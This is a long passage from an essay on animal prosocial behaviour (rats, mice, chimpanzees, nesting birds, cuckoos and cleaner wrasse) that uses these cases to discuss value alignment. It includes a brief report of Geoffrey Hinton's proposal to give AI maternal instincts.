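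Rats are unlikely to free trapped cagemates only to silence their alarm calls. Only about 15% of the recordings from sessions with a trapped cagemate contained such calls. In the 2014 study, trapped rats from familiar and unfamiliar strains called about equally often, but the free rats mostly helped only those from familiar strains.

If rats help because they catch a companion's distress, a drug that calms them should make them help less. In the 2016 study, the team gave some rats midazolam, a tranquilliser, before each session with a trapped cagemate. Each group had 16 rats. Over 12 days, rats opened the door an average of 5.7 times with no injection, 4.0 times after an injection of salt water and once on a high dose of midazolam. Rats on the same high dose opened a restrainer containing chocolate 5.0 times, so they were not too sleepy to push a door. Nadolol blocks some of adrenaline's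 effects on the body but does not enter the brain. Rats given nadolol opened the door 4.3 times, about as often as those given salt water, so a racing heart does not seem to be what makes rats help.

The drug evidence is weaker than it first looks. Rats on a low dose of midazolam opened the door 3.9 times, almost exactly as often as those on salt water, although they did not get faster with practice. Midazolam also made rats more likely to open the chocolate container, so it may have changed what interested them and not just how upset they were. *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour* shows that a very different kind of drug can interfere with helping in a version of the water task. So if rats help less after a drug, that doesn't show that reduced distress was the reason.

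Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues taped the restrainer shut for 40 minutes and measured the stress hormone corticosterone in the free rats' blood. The rats with the largest rise were the slowest to help over the next 12 days, and the size of the rise accounted for about half the variation in speed. Perhaps a rat has to be upset enough to act but not so upset that it freezes. A rat can also relieve its own distress by leaving. In another experiment, rats that could escape from the arena freed their companions less often and took longer to do so. They may have been escaping the sight of the trapped rat or just the brightly lit arena.

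Experiments from the 1950s and 1960s made helping more demanding. Russell Church found in 1959 that rats pressing a lever for food stopped when each press also shocked a neighbouring rat. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* describes a similar set-up for the rhesus monkeys that went without food, with a chain in place of the lever. But frightened rats tend to freeze, so Church's rats may have stopped pressing out of fear and not to spare their neighbours. Freezing cannot explain the results of a 1962 experiment by Rice and Gainer, which *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* describes, because their rats had to press a bar to relieve a rat hanging from a hoist. The rats pressed more when they could see and hear the other rat's discomfort, though they may just have wanted the squealing to stop.

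Curiosity about the equipment is the least convincing of the three explanations for why rats start to help, because only 2 of the 20 rats given an empty restrainer in the 2011 study learned to open it. Once rats have learned to open a restrainer, curiosity or habit may keep them doing it, which would explain why some go on opening an empty one.

### Mice and unconscious companions

A helper has much less to react to when a companion is unconscious and cannot call or struggle. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented mice with an anaesthetised cagemate and another mouse that was awake and moving about. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the mice spent most of their time with the unconscious one. They sniffed it, groomed it and, in about half of cases, pulled its tongue out of its mouth. According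 to ScienceAlert, when the experimenters put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, its cagemate removed it in 80% of cases. Unconscious mice that received this attention walked again sooner than those left alone.

*A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (Sun, Wu and Hong, 2025) describes mice that groomed the heads of sedated companions. Jackson (2025) reports that this grooming also sped up the companions' recovery.

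Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, looked at why the treatment works. Mice spent more time pulling at the tongues of anaesthetised companions than sniffing or grooming them. Ten anaesthetised mice with a companion present got back on their feet sooner than nine without one. When the experimenters pinched the tongue themselves, the mice also recovered sooner, but pinching a hind paw or the back did not shorten recovery. Males treated strangers and cagemates much the same, but females pulled at strangers' tongues less than at cagemates'.

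These results show that the behaviour helps, but not that the mouse is trying to help. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, asks whether the mice intend to revive anyone and warns against reading human motives into them. A mouse might also investigate a motionless cagemate out of curiosity, because the sight is unusual. A simple desire for lively company explains the behaviour poorly, since a lively mouse was available. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report reviving-like behaviour towards dead companions, while Cao and colleagues saw it only towards living mice. Helping dead companions would suggest that the mice respond to stillness and not to any prospect of recovery, although people also try to revive the dead.

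### Answers to the five questions

The behaviour usually serves the values of one companion, and only its momentary wish to get out of a tube or a pool. Even that wish may not last, since rats freed from a tube often go back in. An unconscious mouse wants nothing at the time, so a companion that wakes it is serving its interests rather than a wish.

Rats and mice probably help both because they want company and because they catch the other animal's distress, but nobody has established how much each motive contributes. The motive affects when the helping stops. A rat that wants company has no reason to free a trapped rat when a loose one is available, and a rat that wants relief from its own distress has no reason to free anyone if it can leave. In the experiments that offered these alternatives, helping was weak or became rarer. Whether caught distress could also be a moral reason to help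 is a separate question.

*What information passes, and by what signals?* The animals can see, hear, smell and touch each other through slits in the restrainer. The helper only needs to know that its companion is in trouble and where it is. A single cue, present or absent, is enough to distinguish trouble from no trouble.

Rats that help cagemates also help strangers of their own strain, but mostly not rats of unfamiliar strains. The tests of whether rats help against their own interest are poor. The helpers gave up little in the chocolate tests, and the rats that gave up food to spare a neighbour a shock may just have been afraid.

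Language used by others played almost no part in the rats' helping. People built the doors, and the half-open door in the restrainer experiments may have given the rats a hint. But no one told them what to do or rewarded them for doing it, and they had not grown up among rats that could talk. If their helping falls short of robust alignment, the fit is too weak or the aim is wrong, and dependence on language is not the reason.

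## Chimpanzees and monkeys: help, indifference and violence

A rat that frees its cagemate only needs to notice that something is wrong. A chimpanzee may be able to tell what someone else is trying to do and help them do it, which would align its actions more closely with the other's aims. Experiments on whether chimpanzees do this have had opposite results, in one case with animals from the same group.

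### Sticks and doors

*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) tested 36 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. One experimenter pulled a wooden stick out of the hand of a second man, whom the chimpanzees barely knew, and left it where the chimpanzee could reach it but the second man could not. The second man either reached for the stick or only looked at it, and he either held a piece of banana as a reward or had no food. Nine chimpanzees faced each combination, for ten trials of up to a minute each.

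Chimpanzees handed a man a stick more often when he reached for it than when he didn't, whether or not he offered a banana in return. Of the 18 chimpanzees that saw him reach, 12 helped at least once, as did 16 of 18 children aged 18 months in a similar test with a pen. When nobody was there, the chimpanzees often picked up the stick but put it back outside in only 5 of 72 trials, so playing with it doesn't explain why they handed it over.

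The chimpanzees needed more prompting than the children. For the first 30 seconds, the adult focused mainly on the object. After that, the adult also called the child or chimpanzee by name and looked back and forth between them and the object. The children gave 77% of their help in the first 30 seconds, and the chimpanzees gave 47% of theirs.

The team then made helping harder by requiring the chimpanzees to climb 2.5 metres to fetch the stick. Those that had helped before still helped without a reward, but about equally often whether or not the man reached for it. Warneken and colleagues think the chimpanzees had already learned that he wanted the stick. A habit of handing over sticks would produce the same result, and Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) point out in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* that caregivers had sometimes rewarded these chimpanzees for handing things back.

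For this reason, the third experiment used a new task and a chimpanzee in need of help. A chain held shut a door with food behind it, and only a chimpanzee in another room could release the chain. In control trials, the food was behind a different door that neither animal could open, so releasing the chain didn't help. In the first two trials, the nine helpers released the chain 67% of the time when it helped and 56% when it didn't. In the last two, they released it 89% of the time when it helped and 39% when it didn't. The animals in each pair were unrelated and never swapped roles, and the helpers did not beg for a share afterwards.

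### Food for a partner

*Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (Silk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2005) tested whether chimpanzees would feed a groupmate when doing so didn't reduce their own food. A chimpanzee chose between two options by pulling a rope or a hose. Both brought it the same food, but one also delivered food to the neighbouring enclosure, which sometimes held a familiar groupmate and was sometimes empty. A chimpanzee that cares whether its groupmate eats should deliver food to that enclosure more often when the groupmate is there than when it is empty.

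Seven chimpanzees in Louisiana chose that option 58% of the time with a partner and 56% alone. Eleven in Texas chose it 48% of the time in both conditions. None of the 18 chose it significantly more often with a partner present. In extra trials, one option fed only the chooser and the other fed only the partner. The Texas chimpanzees fed themselves in 94% of the choices they made, so they were not pulling at random. In *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues (2008) again found no generosity when feeding a groupmate took very little effort.

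### Why the results differ

The chimpanzee behind the chained door was visibly struggling with a problem, while Silk's partners were only waiting for food. Warneken and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees in the food tests were preoccupied with their own food and saw no sign that anyone needed help. This is plausible, but some of Silk's partners did make begging gestures, with little effect.

A request may be more effective when it concerns a particular object. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths and gave each the tool that its neighbour needed. One might have a straw but need a stick. They passed tools across when their neighbour requested them. They may have been giving in to begging, as Tennie and colleagues suggest, but even then they learned from the request what to hand over.

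Two findings count against the idea that food makes chimpanzees more competitive than sticks do. Chimpanzees helped with the chained door even though it led to food, and Tennie and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which chimpanzees were no less willing to deliver food than other items.

Another possibility is that choosing between two sets of payoffs is a poor test of concern. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* reports that animals generally act more helpfully when somebody needs assistance than when they choose between benefits. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a food-choice experiment in which human five-year-olds did not favour the option that benefited a partner, and seven-year-olds did so only when they got the better reward themselves. Chimpanzees behaved like the older children. Such choices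 don't show that five-year-olds are indifferent to everyone's welfare, so Silk's title overstates what her experiment can show about chimpanzees.

Apparent generosity in these tests can also be misleading. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, chimpanzees slightly favoured the option that fed a partner, but the preference disappeared in a control condition. They seem to have been drawn to wherever there was more food. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, six chimpanzees chose the option that fed both animals 79% of the time, but the pairs were mothers and their offspring. When they could feed only themselves or only their partner, they preferred to feed themselves.

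The results for monkeys are mixed as well. In *Animal Moral Psychologies*, Monsó and Andrews list capuchins, marmosets and cotton-top tamarins among the animals that have preferred to feed a partner as well as themselves. But in *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior*, capuchins tested on a touchscreen showed no such preference.

### Helping or just pulling the peg

Tennie and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees intend the benefits they cause, using the same group of chimpanzees that had earlier helped with sticks and doors. A chimpanzee could pull out a peg attached to a food box in another chimpanzee's room. For six of the helpers, this unlocked the box so that the partner could shake food out. For seven others, it locked the box and kept the partner from getting any food. Chimpanzees that want to help should pull the peg more often when it unlocks the box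 than when it locks it.

Both groups pulled the peg often at first (83% and 86% of the time) and then lost interest. Later checks suggested that they had not understood the box from watching it, so this result doesn't show indifference. The team therefore let each chimpanzee work the box for its own food. Those whose peg unlocked the box then pulled it 96% of the time, and the others never did. But when a partner was back in the room with the food, both groups rarely pulled the peg, whether it unlocked the box or locked it.

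Tennie and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees in earlier experiments may only have been attracted to whatever another animal was working on. This explanation fits one finding from the chained-door experiment, that helpers released the chain more often when the other chimpanzee came up to the chained door. A chimpanzee at the door would draw the helper's attention to the chain whether or not the helper cared about the other's goal.

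Interest in the peg faded over the trials, but in the door experiment the chimpanzees released the chain increasingly often when it helped and less and less often when it didn't. They seem to have been learning when help is useful. But chimpanzees that fully understood the peg still did not use it to help a partner, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent wish to help. Both experiments are small. Together they suggest that chimpanzees sometimes act on another's goal, but not reliably.

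### Comfort and adoption

Laboratory tests may miss help that matters more to chimpanzees. After a fight, a bystander will sometimes hug, touch or groom the victim, which researchers call consolation. Romero, Castellanos and de Waal (2010), in *Consolation as possible expression of sympathetic concern among chimpanzees*, consider it similar to the comfort children give. According to Scientific American's *Simian Solicitude*, the team watched about 30 chimpanzees over eight years and analysed about 3,000 cases.

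Researchers have firmly established that chimpanzees console each other, but not why. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that consolation calms the victim. Tennie and colleagues write that victims do not appear to become less stressed, and that consolers benefit because they suffer less aggression themselves. In *Receiving Post-Conflict Affiliation from the Enemy's Friend Reconciles Former Opponents*, Wittig and Boesch (2010) consider another explanation, that a bystander makes peace on behalf of a friend who was in the fight. *Monkey see, monkey feel?* suggests that the bystander may also be calming itself, because fights upset those who only watch them.

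Consolation is selective too. *Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation* (Brooker, Webb and colleagues, 2025) found that chimpanzees mostly console close social partners. Among monkeys, researchers have observed consolation in Tonkean macaques but not in Japanese macaques or baboons.

Adoption demands much more of an adult. *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bolé and colleagues, 2010) reports 18 adoptions over 27 years in the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire. To count as adopting an orphan, an adult had to stay with it for at least two months, wait for it on journeys, protect it in conflicts and share food with it. Adult chimpanzees at Taï do not normally wait for young that are not their own.

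Males carried out ten of the adoptions. Genetic tests on four of the orphans adopted by adult males showed that one had been adopted by its father and three by unrelated males. One of the unrelated males, Porthos, looked after an infant called Gia for 17 months until he died, and carried her on his back even during dangerous encounters with neighbouring groups. Another, Fredy, cracked 196 nuts in about two hours one day and shared pieces of 79% of them with his adopted infant.

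The possibility that an adopted male might grow up to be an ally cannot explain why males adopt females. Tennie and colleagues object that adoptions typically begin long after the mother's death, but seven of the 18 adoptions at Taï began within days of it.

Adopted orphans were no more likely than other orphans to be alive two years after their mothers' deaths, though Boesch and colleagues think high death rates in the whole population may have hidden a benefit. Adoption by unrelated chimpanzees seems to vary by place, since *'Adoption' by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* reports that adopters in East Africa include older siblings, a grandmother and females without young of their own.

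These adoptions are the best evidence that a chimpanzee can keep acting in line with another's needs over time. They also show that this care has limits, since a middle-ranking male called Ulysse gave up two orphans after his rivals began to harass them.

### Unequal pay and punishment

A group may also have values about how its members treat each other, such as fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the best-known experiment on this, by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003). Pairs of capuchin monkeys did the same task, but one monkey got a piece of cucumber and the other got a grape, which capuchins prefer. The monkeys that got cucumber became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

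The obvious explanation is that the monkey compares its reward with its partner's and resents the difference. The "social disappointment" explanation is that the monkey objects because the experimenter has treated it worse than it expected, and that it would object whatever its partner got. If so, it should object less when a machine hands out the cucumber, because it has no reason to expect better from a machine. A monkey that minds the inequality should object whether the cucumber comes from a person or a machine.

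Recent reanalyses have not settled whether animals dislike inequity. The encyclopedia cites Ritov and colleagues (2024) against the claim, and Radovanović and colleagues (2025) in support of it and against the disappointment explanation. Results also conflict for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other accepts or refuses. In some studies, chimpanzees seemed to consider what their partners expected, but Jensen and colleagues, in a 2007 experiment, presented them as simply maximising their own reward.

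Even if capuchins do compare rewards, refusing cucumber is weak evidence of a shared value of fairness, because the monkey that refuses is the one that got less. Any animal can dislike getting less than another, but an animal that valued fairness would also hold back when it got more. Silk and colleagues write that chimpanzees sometimes reject exchanges that give them less than others, but that there is no evidence they mind getting more.

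Punishment could show that a group upholds a standard, and it could enforce that standard as courts enforce contracts. Third-party punishment, in which an individual that has not been harmed punishes another for harming somebody else, would be the strongest evidence. A chimpanzee that hits back at a thief may only want its food back, but one that punishes the theft of another's food has less to gain, so it is more likely to be following a rule against stealing.

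Riedl and colleagues (2012) tested chimpanzees for third-party punishment and found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the evidence from animals "mixed at best" and reports the objection that experiments like this one may miss some of the ways animals punish. Human groups also differ in how much they punish on others' behalf, so the absence of such punishment in chimpanzees would not prove that they have no shared standards.

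Chimpanzees may have a norm about how to treat infants. They let infants in their group do things they would not tolerate from adults. In a study by Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015), captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of other chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of a group hunting monkeys. The researchers suggest that killing an infant violates a norm. But the chimpanzees might have looked longer because the sight was rare or frightening, so the result doesn't show that they thought the killer should have acted differently.

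### Killing, and whose values count

As those videos show, chimpanzees sometimes kill infants, and they also kill adults. Boesch and others reported lethal violence between groups in the Taï forest two years before the report on adoption there. The neighbours Porthos met while carrying Gia were a danger to them both.

Violence happens within groups too. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells an incident that Carl Safina described in 2020. Duane, a male who had once ranked highest in his wild community, had started leading females away from the others to dominate them for sex. A female called Lola misunderstood him and offered to mate where they were. He tried repeatedly to get her to follow, then beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries.

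The misunderstanding seems to support LaCroix, because Duane wanted something that was not in front of them and had no good way to tell her. But their aims also conflicted. He wanted to isolate and control her, and telling her so would not have made his aim fit hers. This is a single incident, and Safina's explanation that Duane acted out of frustrated rage is an interpretation.

People who read about Duane tend to feel that he did something terrible. Some philosophers reply that animals are answerable only to their own communities' standards. On this view, other chimpanzees might rightly hold Duane to account, if they can, but humans should not. But this also makes it hard to praise Binti Jua, a gorilla in an Illinois zoo who cradled an unconscious three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and kept the other gorillas away from him.

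Value alignment avoids this difficulty because it is a relation between particular parties. We can say that Binti Jua's conduct matched what the boy's parents wanted without deciding whether she deserves praise. But we always have to specify whose values we mean, because an animal can act in line with its own group's values and against human ones. A male chimpanzee that helps attack a neighbouring group may be doing what his companions want. If people trained him never to fight, his behaviour would match their values better but might match his companions' values worse.

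Conformity to a group can be harmless. In an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, researchers trained groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either blue or pink corn. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference adopted it, although both colours were available. This may show only that they copied what the others ate.

The necessity claim is about alignment between any agents, so chimpanzees don't have to share human values to refute it. If the question is how well chimpanzees are aligned with their own group, killing outsiders doesn't count against them. The killing of Lola does, because she was a member of the group and Duane's aims overrode hers.

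### Answers to the five questions

The help usually benefits one individual. The man wanted a stick and the chimpanzee at the door wanted food, but an adopted orphan has needs that last for months or years, and these are closer to what people mean by values. The benefit to a whole group is clearest when its members defend it together, which harms neighbouring groups.

Concern for another individual is a reasonable explanation for the longest adoptions by unrelated males. It is a weaker explanation for consolation, which may protect or calm the consoler, and for the peg and door experiments, where the equipment itself may attract the helper's attention.

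An outstretched arm or a begging hand can identify an object, and a whimper can show that an orphan has fallen behind. About half the times the chimpanzees helped with the stick, they did so only after the man had called them and looked from them to the stick. Lola could not have learned from any of these signals where Duane wanted her to go.

Chimpanzees have used a newly learned skill to open a door for another, and some have climbed to fetch a stick without being rewarded. But in the peg experiment, chimpanzees that knew how to get food for themselves did not use that knowledge to help a partner. When mothers and offspring chose on a touchscreen, they fed themselves if they could not feed both. Chimpanzees that adopt others' young make much larger sacrifices, though one adopter, Ulysse, stopped when his rivals made it too hard.

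Human language may have had some influence on the sanctuary chimpanzees, since caregivers had rewarded them for handing over objects and the experimenter called them by name. It played no part in the adoptions at Taï, where the adopters were wild chimpanzees and the observers only watched.

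## Parents, ants and cleaner fish: shared interests and enforced exchange

Porthos carried an orphan he had not fathered, but most animals that feed and defend young are the parents. Parents' interests overlap with those of their offspring because they share genes. Unrelated animals can also come to behave as others want when cheating loses them a meal or gets them chased. Neither arrangement needs language, and both have limits.

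### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping another animal at the expense of the helper's own reproduction. His rule is rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the animal it helps, both counted in offspring. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that a gene in one is also in the other because both inherited it from a common ancestor.

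A parent has a 1/2 chance of passing any given gene to a given child. Two such steps connect full siblings through each parent, up to the parent and down again, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Adding the paths through both parents gives a relatedness, r, of 1/2. Four steps connect first cousins through each of their two shared grandparents, so each path gives 1/16 and r is 1/8.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring it would otherwise have had, and this lets a relative raise three more. If the relative is a full sibling, rb is 3/2, which is more than the one offspring given up, so selection favours the help. If the relative is a cousin, rb is only 3/8 and selection works against the help. Selection would favour helping a cousin only if the cousin gained more than eight offspring.

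Help can satisfy the rule without the helper having any aims, as with biological altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ants that rescue trapped relatives among its examples of animal helping, and they are a borderline case. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and her colleagues tied an ant down with nylon thread and half buried it in sand. Its nestmates dug away the sand, pulled at its legs and bit the thread. They did nothing for ants from other colonies, or for nestmates that the researchers had anaesthetised. The ants help precisely and choose the right individuals, but their help seems to depend on some signal from the victim, and it is hard to say whether an ant wants its nestmate to be free.

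### What a cry can tell a parent

Animals feed their young without calculating relatedness. A female rat that has never been pregnant usually avoids or even attacks newborn pups, although she begins to look after them after about a week in their constant company. A mother rat looks after her pups from birth. Her progesterone falls and her oestrogen and prolactin rise towards the end of pregnancy, and oxytocin acts on her brain during the birth. Together these hormones change her aims without persuasion, by making pups attractive to her.

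Young animals signal to their parents when they need help. A rat pup that gets cold outside the nest gives ultrasonic calls, and its mother follows them to fetch it. Parents can tell from a human baby's cry that something is wrong and roughly how serious it is, but adults are poor at judging from the sound alone whether the baby is hungry, tired or in pain. Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede found in 2014 that mother deer even approached loudspeakers playing the distress cries of infant seals and humans, as long as the pitch was close to a fawn's.

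Parents can manage with so little information because they can keep trying. Suppose a baby cries for eight equally likely reasons, each with its own remedy, and all its cries sound alike. In LaCroix's guessing game, a pair with one signal succeeds 1/8 of the time. But a parent can feed the baby, then change its nappy, then rock it, waiting after each attempt to see whether the crying stops, which is also a signal. The parent is sure to find the remedy within eight attempts and needs 4.5 on average. This method takes time and is unsuitable when a wrong remedy could do harm, as a wrong medicine could.

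### Where parents and young disagree

A parent is equally related to all its offspring, but each of them is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers showed that this puts parents and offspring in conflict. If a caterpillar is worth 3 units of survival to a begging chick and 4 to its full sibling, the parent does better by feeding the sibling. But the begging chick does better by eating the caterpillar itself, because its sibling's survival counts only half as much as its own towards passing on its genes, which reduces the 4 units to 2. Parent and chick disagree whenever the sibling's gain is between one and two times the chick's loss. With half-siblings, the disagreement extends to four times the loss.

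Nestlings therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Science News explains that they might gain by getting more food from a parent even if this leaves it less able to raise later broods, though the drawbacks of begging may keep them fairly honest. Begging uses energy and can attract predators, and extra food for one chick may leave less for its siblings. James Briskie and his colleagues reported in 1994 that chicks beg more loudly in bird species whose nestmates are less closely related, as expected if kinship restrains them. Chicks of parasitic species, which share no genes with their nestmates, also beg intensely, but Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) point out that they may simply need more food.

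Giant pandas often have twins, and in the wild the mother usually raises one and leaves the other to die. Male lions that take over a pride commonly kill its cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Hamilton's rule fits both cases, because the new males are generally unrelated to the cubs, and a panda that tried to raise two might lose both. The abandoned panda can cry as loudly as its twin, and in neither case would more information about the cubs' needs save them.

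### The cuckoo chick

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. A few hours after hatching, still naked and blind, the chick pushes any other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight (Davies, 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*).

In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) found that a single cuckoo chick uses its begging calls to get reed warblers to bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood. A cuckoo chick calls about 5.6 times a second, compared with about 0.3 times for one reed warbler chick and 3.6 times for a brood. When the researchers put a single blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in a warbler nest, the hosts brought it less food than they brought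 a cuckoo. When the researchers also played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the chick, the hosts fed it as much as a cuckoo. The calls of a warbler brood had the same effect.

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, examined how reed warbler chicks' begging signals work and how the cuckoo exploits them. Warbler parents judge how much food to bring by sight as well as sound. A cuckoo chick has only one open mouth to show them, and it compensates by calling rapidly. A warbler chick has less to gain from calling as fast, because it would share the extra food with its nestmates.

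Parents that don't notice a cuckoo in their nest may still be following the best rule available, which is to accept any chick they find there. Davies credits this explanation to the zoologist Arnon Lotem. If the birds learned what their young look like from their first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, they would reject their own chicks for the rest of their lives.

Reed warblers do throw out some cuckoo eggs, and Davies calculates when rejecting an egg that resembles their own benefits the warblers. A pair that accepts every egg raises 4 of its own young if there is no cuckoo egg and none if there is. A pair that rejects suspicious eggs sometimes throws out its own by mistake, so it averages 3.6 without a cuckoo egg and 1.75 with one. If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting is better when 3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p exceeds 4(1 − p), or when p is above about 19%. Across Britain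 the figure was about 6%, so accepting was usually the better policy. The warblers became much readier to reject a similar egg when researchers set a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, so they do use extra information, although they usually have very little.

Other parasites are similarly successful. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that 43% of the feedings its researchers saw came from magpies that had not raised the cuckoo, although adult birds often attack unrelated young that beg from them. However, *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that exaggerated begging reduced the care that foster parents gave in one uncommon host.

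The warbler's behaviour serves the cuckoo chick very well, but the chick does nothing the warbler needs. Kinship produced parents that respond to hungry calls in their nest, which is a good substitute for caring about their own young except when the calls come from a chick that isn't theirs.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed parental care as a model for AI. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he argued at a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* adds that he does not expect people to succeed in keeping such machines permanently subservient. Fei-Fei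 Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI. The animal cases raise further doubts. A baby controls its mother only in part, since she also decides what is good for it and may put another child first. Her care evolved because she shares genes with her offspring. AI systems share no genes with their users, so designers would have to produce the care in some other way. Reed warblers' instincts can lead them to feed cuckoo chicks, so designers would also need a more reliable way to specify whom the system should care for.

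### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger reef fish, called its "clients". Both sides gain, but their interests conflict over what the cleaner eats. *Cleaner wrasse prefer client mucus* (Grutter and Bshary, 2003) found that cleaners prefer the client's protective mucus to the parasites that clients most need removed. A client jolts when the cleaner bites off mucus. Clients with access to only one cleaner typically chase it after such a bite, while those that can reach several swim off and try another next time.

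Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether these reactions make cleaners behave better, using 24 cleaners and plastic plates on levers as clients. Each plate held seven bits of prawn, which stood for mucus, and seven bits of a less tasty mixture containing fish flakes, which stood for parasites. All 24 fish preferred prawn, which made up 91% of the first seven items they ate. Each fish then had six lessons. Eating prawn had no consequences for eight of the fish. For another eight, it made the plate leave immediately, and for the last eight, it made the plate chase them around the tank for a second or two.

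In the final test, the plate did nothing, whatever the fish ate. The eight fish that had never met a penalty went from eating 92% prawn to 100%. The other two groups ate significantly less prawn than they had at the start. They could now have eaten all the prawn without penalty, but they had only one such test and no way of knowing that the penalties had stopped. The experiment doesn't show how long their restraint would last without penalties.

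Cleaners also control each other. They sometimes work in male-female pairs, and a field and laboratory study described in Practical Fishkeeping's *Pairs of Cleaner wrasse provide better service* found that clients get better treatment from a pair, mainly because the smaller female cheats less. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), tested whether the male's aggression makes her cheat less. They gave eight pairs a plate of prawn and flakes and took it away for a minute as soon as either fish ate prawn.

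Males chased females more often when the female had caused the plate to be removed. After a chase, the female was less likely to eat prawn from the second plate and ate more flakes for each piece of prawn, and the male got more food. When the researchers used a partition to stop the male from chasing, a female that had cheated was just as likely to cheat again, and the male gained nothing. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the partition trials make it hard to explain the female's restraint by the loss of the plate alone.

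In *Reluctant hero?* (2010), Raihani says that males punish cheating females to protect their own meal, not the client. The behavior resembles third-party punishment, in which a bystander defends a victim, and which Riedl and colleagues failed to find in chimpanzees, but the male himself loses food when the female cheats. His response therefore fits the standard biological definition quoted in *Punishment*, in which a harmed individual accepts a temporary loss to punish a cheat and gains later because the cheat behaves better. A follow-up experiment described in Discover's *The Punishment Must Fit the Crime* used plates with either four or eight bits of flake, and found that males punished more severely when the female's cheating made them lose more food.

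Cheating is more common where nobody punishes it. Female cleaner fish never punish males, and Raihani suggests in Earthdive's *Punishment pays for cleaners* that this may be part of the reason males cheat so much. Females cooperate more with unfamiliar males, which are more aggressive, according to *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*. Females also seem to respond to whether a male can see them feed. But in the two experiments in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, the males' punishment did not depend on what they could see, so it is unclear exactly what males react to.

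### Why the exchange holds together

Cleaner fish and their clients can hold each other to a bargain without language, a court or written terms, which answers a question left open in the discussion of contracts. The client feels a bite immediately, so the cleaner has little chance of hiding it. The cleaner learns the terms of the bargain from what happens after it bites, and it has more than 2,000 interactions a day in which to learn.

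The client does have one secret, which is how much it needs cleaning. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, built this into a model of a single visit. The client's benefit from staying starts at its need, k, and falls steadily with time, t, as the parasites disappear. If the cleaner is cheating at a rate x, the client's net benefit at that moment is

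w = k − t − x,

and the client leaves when w reaches zero. For simplicity, the cleaner in the model gains only from cheating. A cleaner that knew k could always cheat at a rate just below k − t, which would keep the client there and leave it with almost nothing. As it doesn't know k, it has to be more careful, and clients with a greater need than it allows for keep some of the benefit. They gain from private information in the same way as the strong labourer who collected an extra 30. Here an information asymmetry protects the weaker party, whereas LaCroix treats such asymmetries mainly as a source of misalignment.

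The model also predicts that cleaners will cheat less as a visit goes on, because the client has less reason to stay. Pessina and colleagues found this pattern in the wild and in the laboratory. It held even for *Labroides bicolor*, a cleaner that roams over large areas and so has less to gain from a particular client's return. The threat that the client will end the current visit seems to be enough to limit cheating, even without the threat of losing its future visits.

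None of this changes what the cleaner prefers to eat. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish*, well-fed cleaners ate more of the food they liked less, but only when the temptation to cheat was low. The Caribbean cleaning goby is better aligned with its clients. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Cleaner gobies offer a good, honest service*, it prefers parasites to mucus and seems to cheat only when the parasites have run out. Its clients have less need to control it because it already prefers the food they want it to eat.

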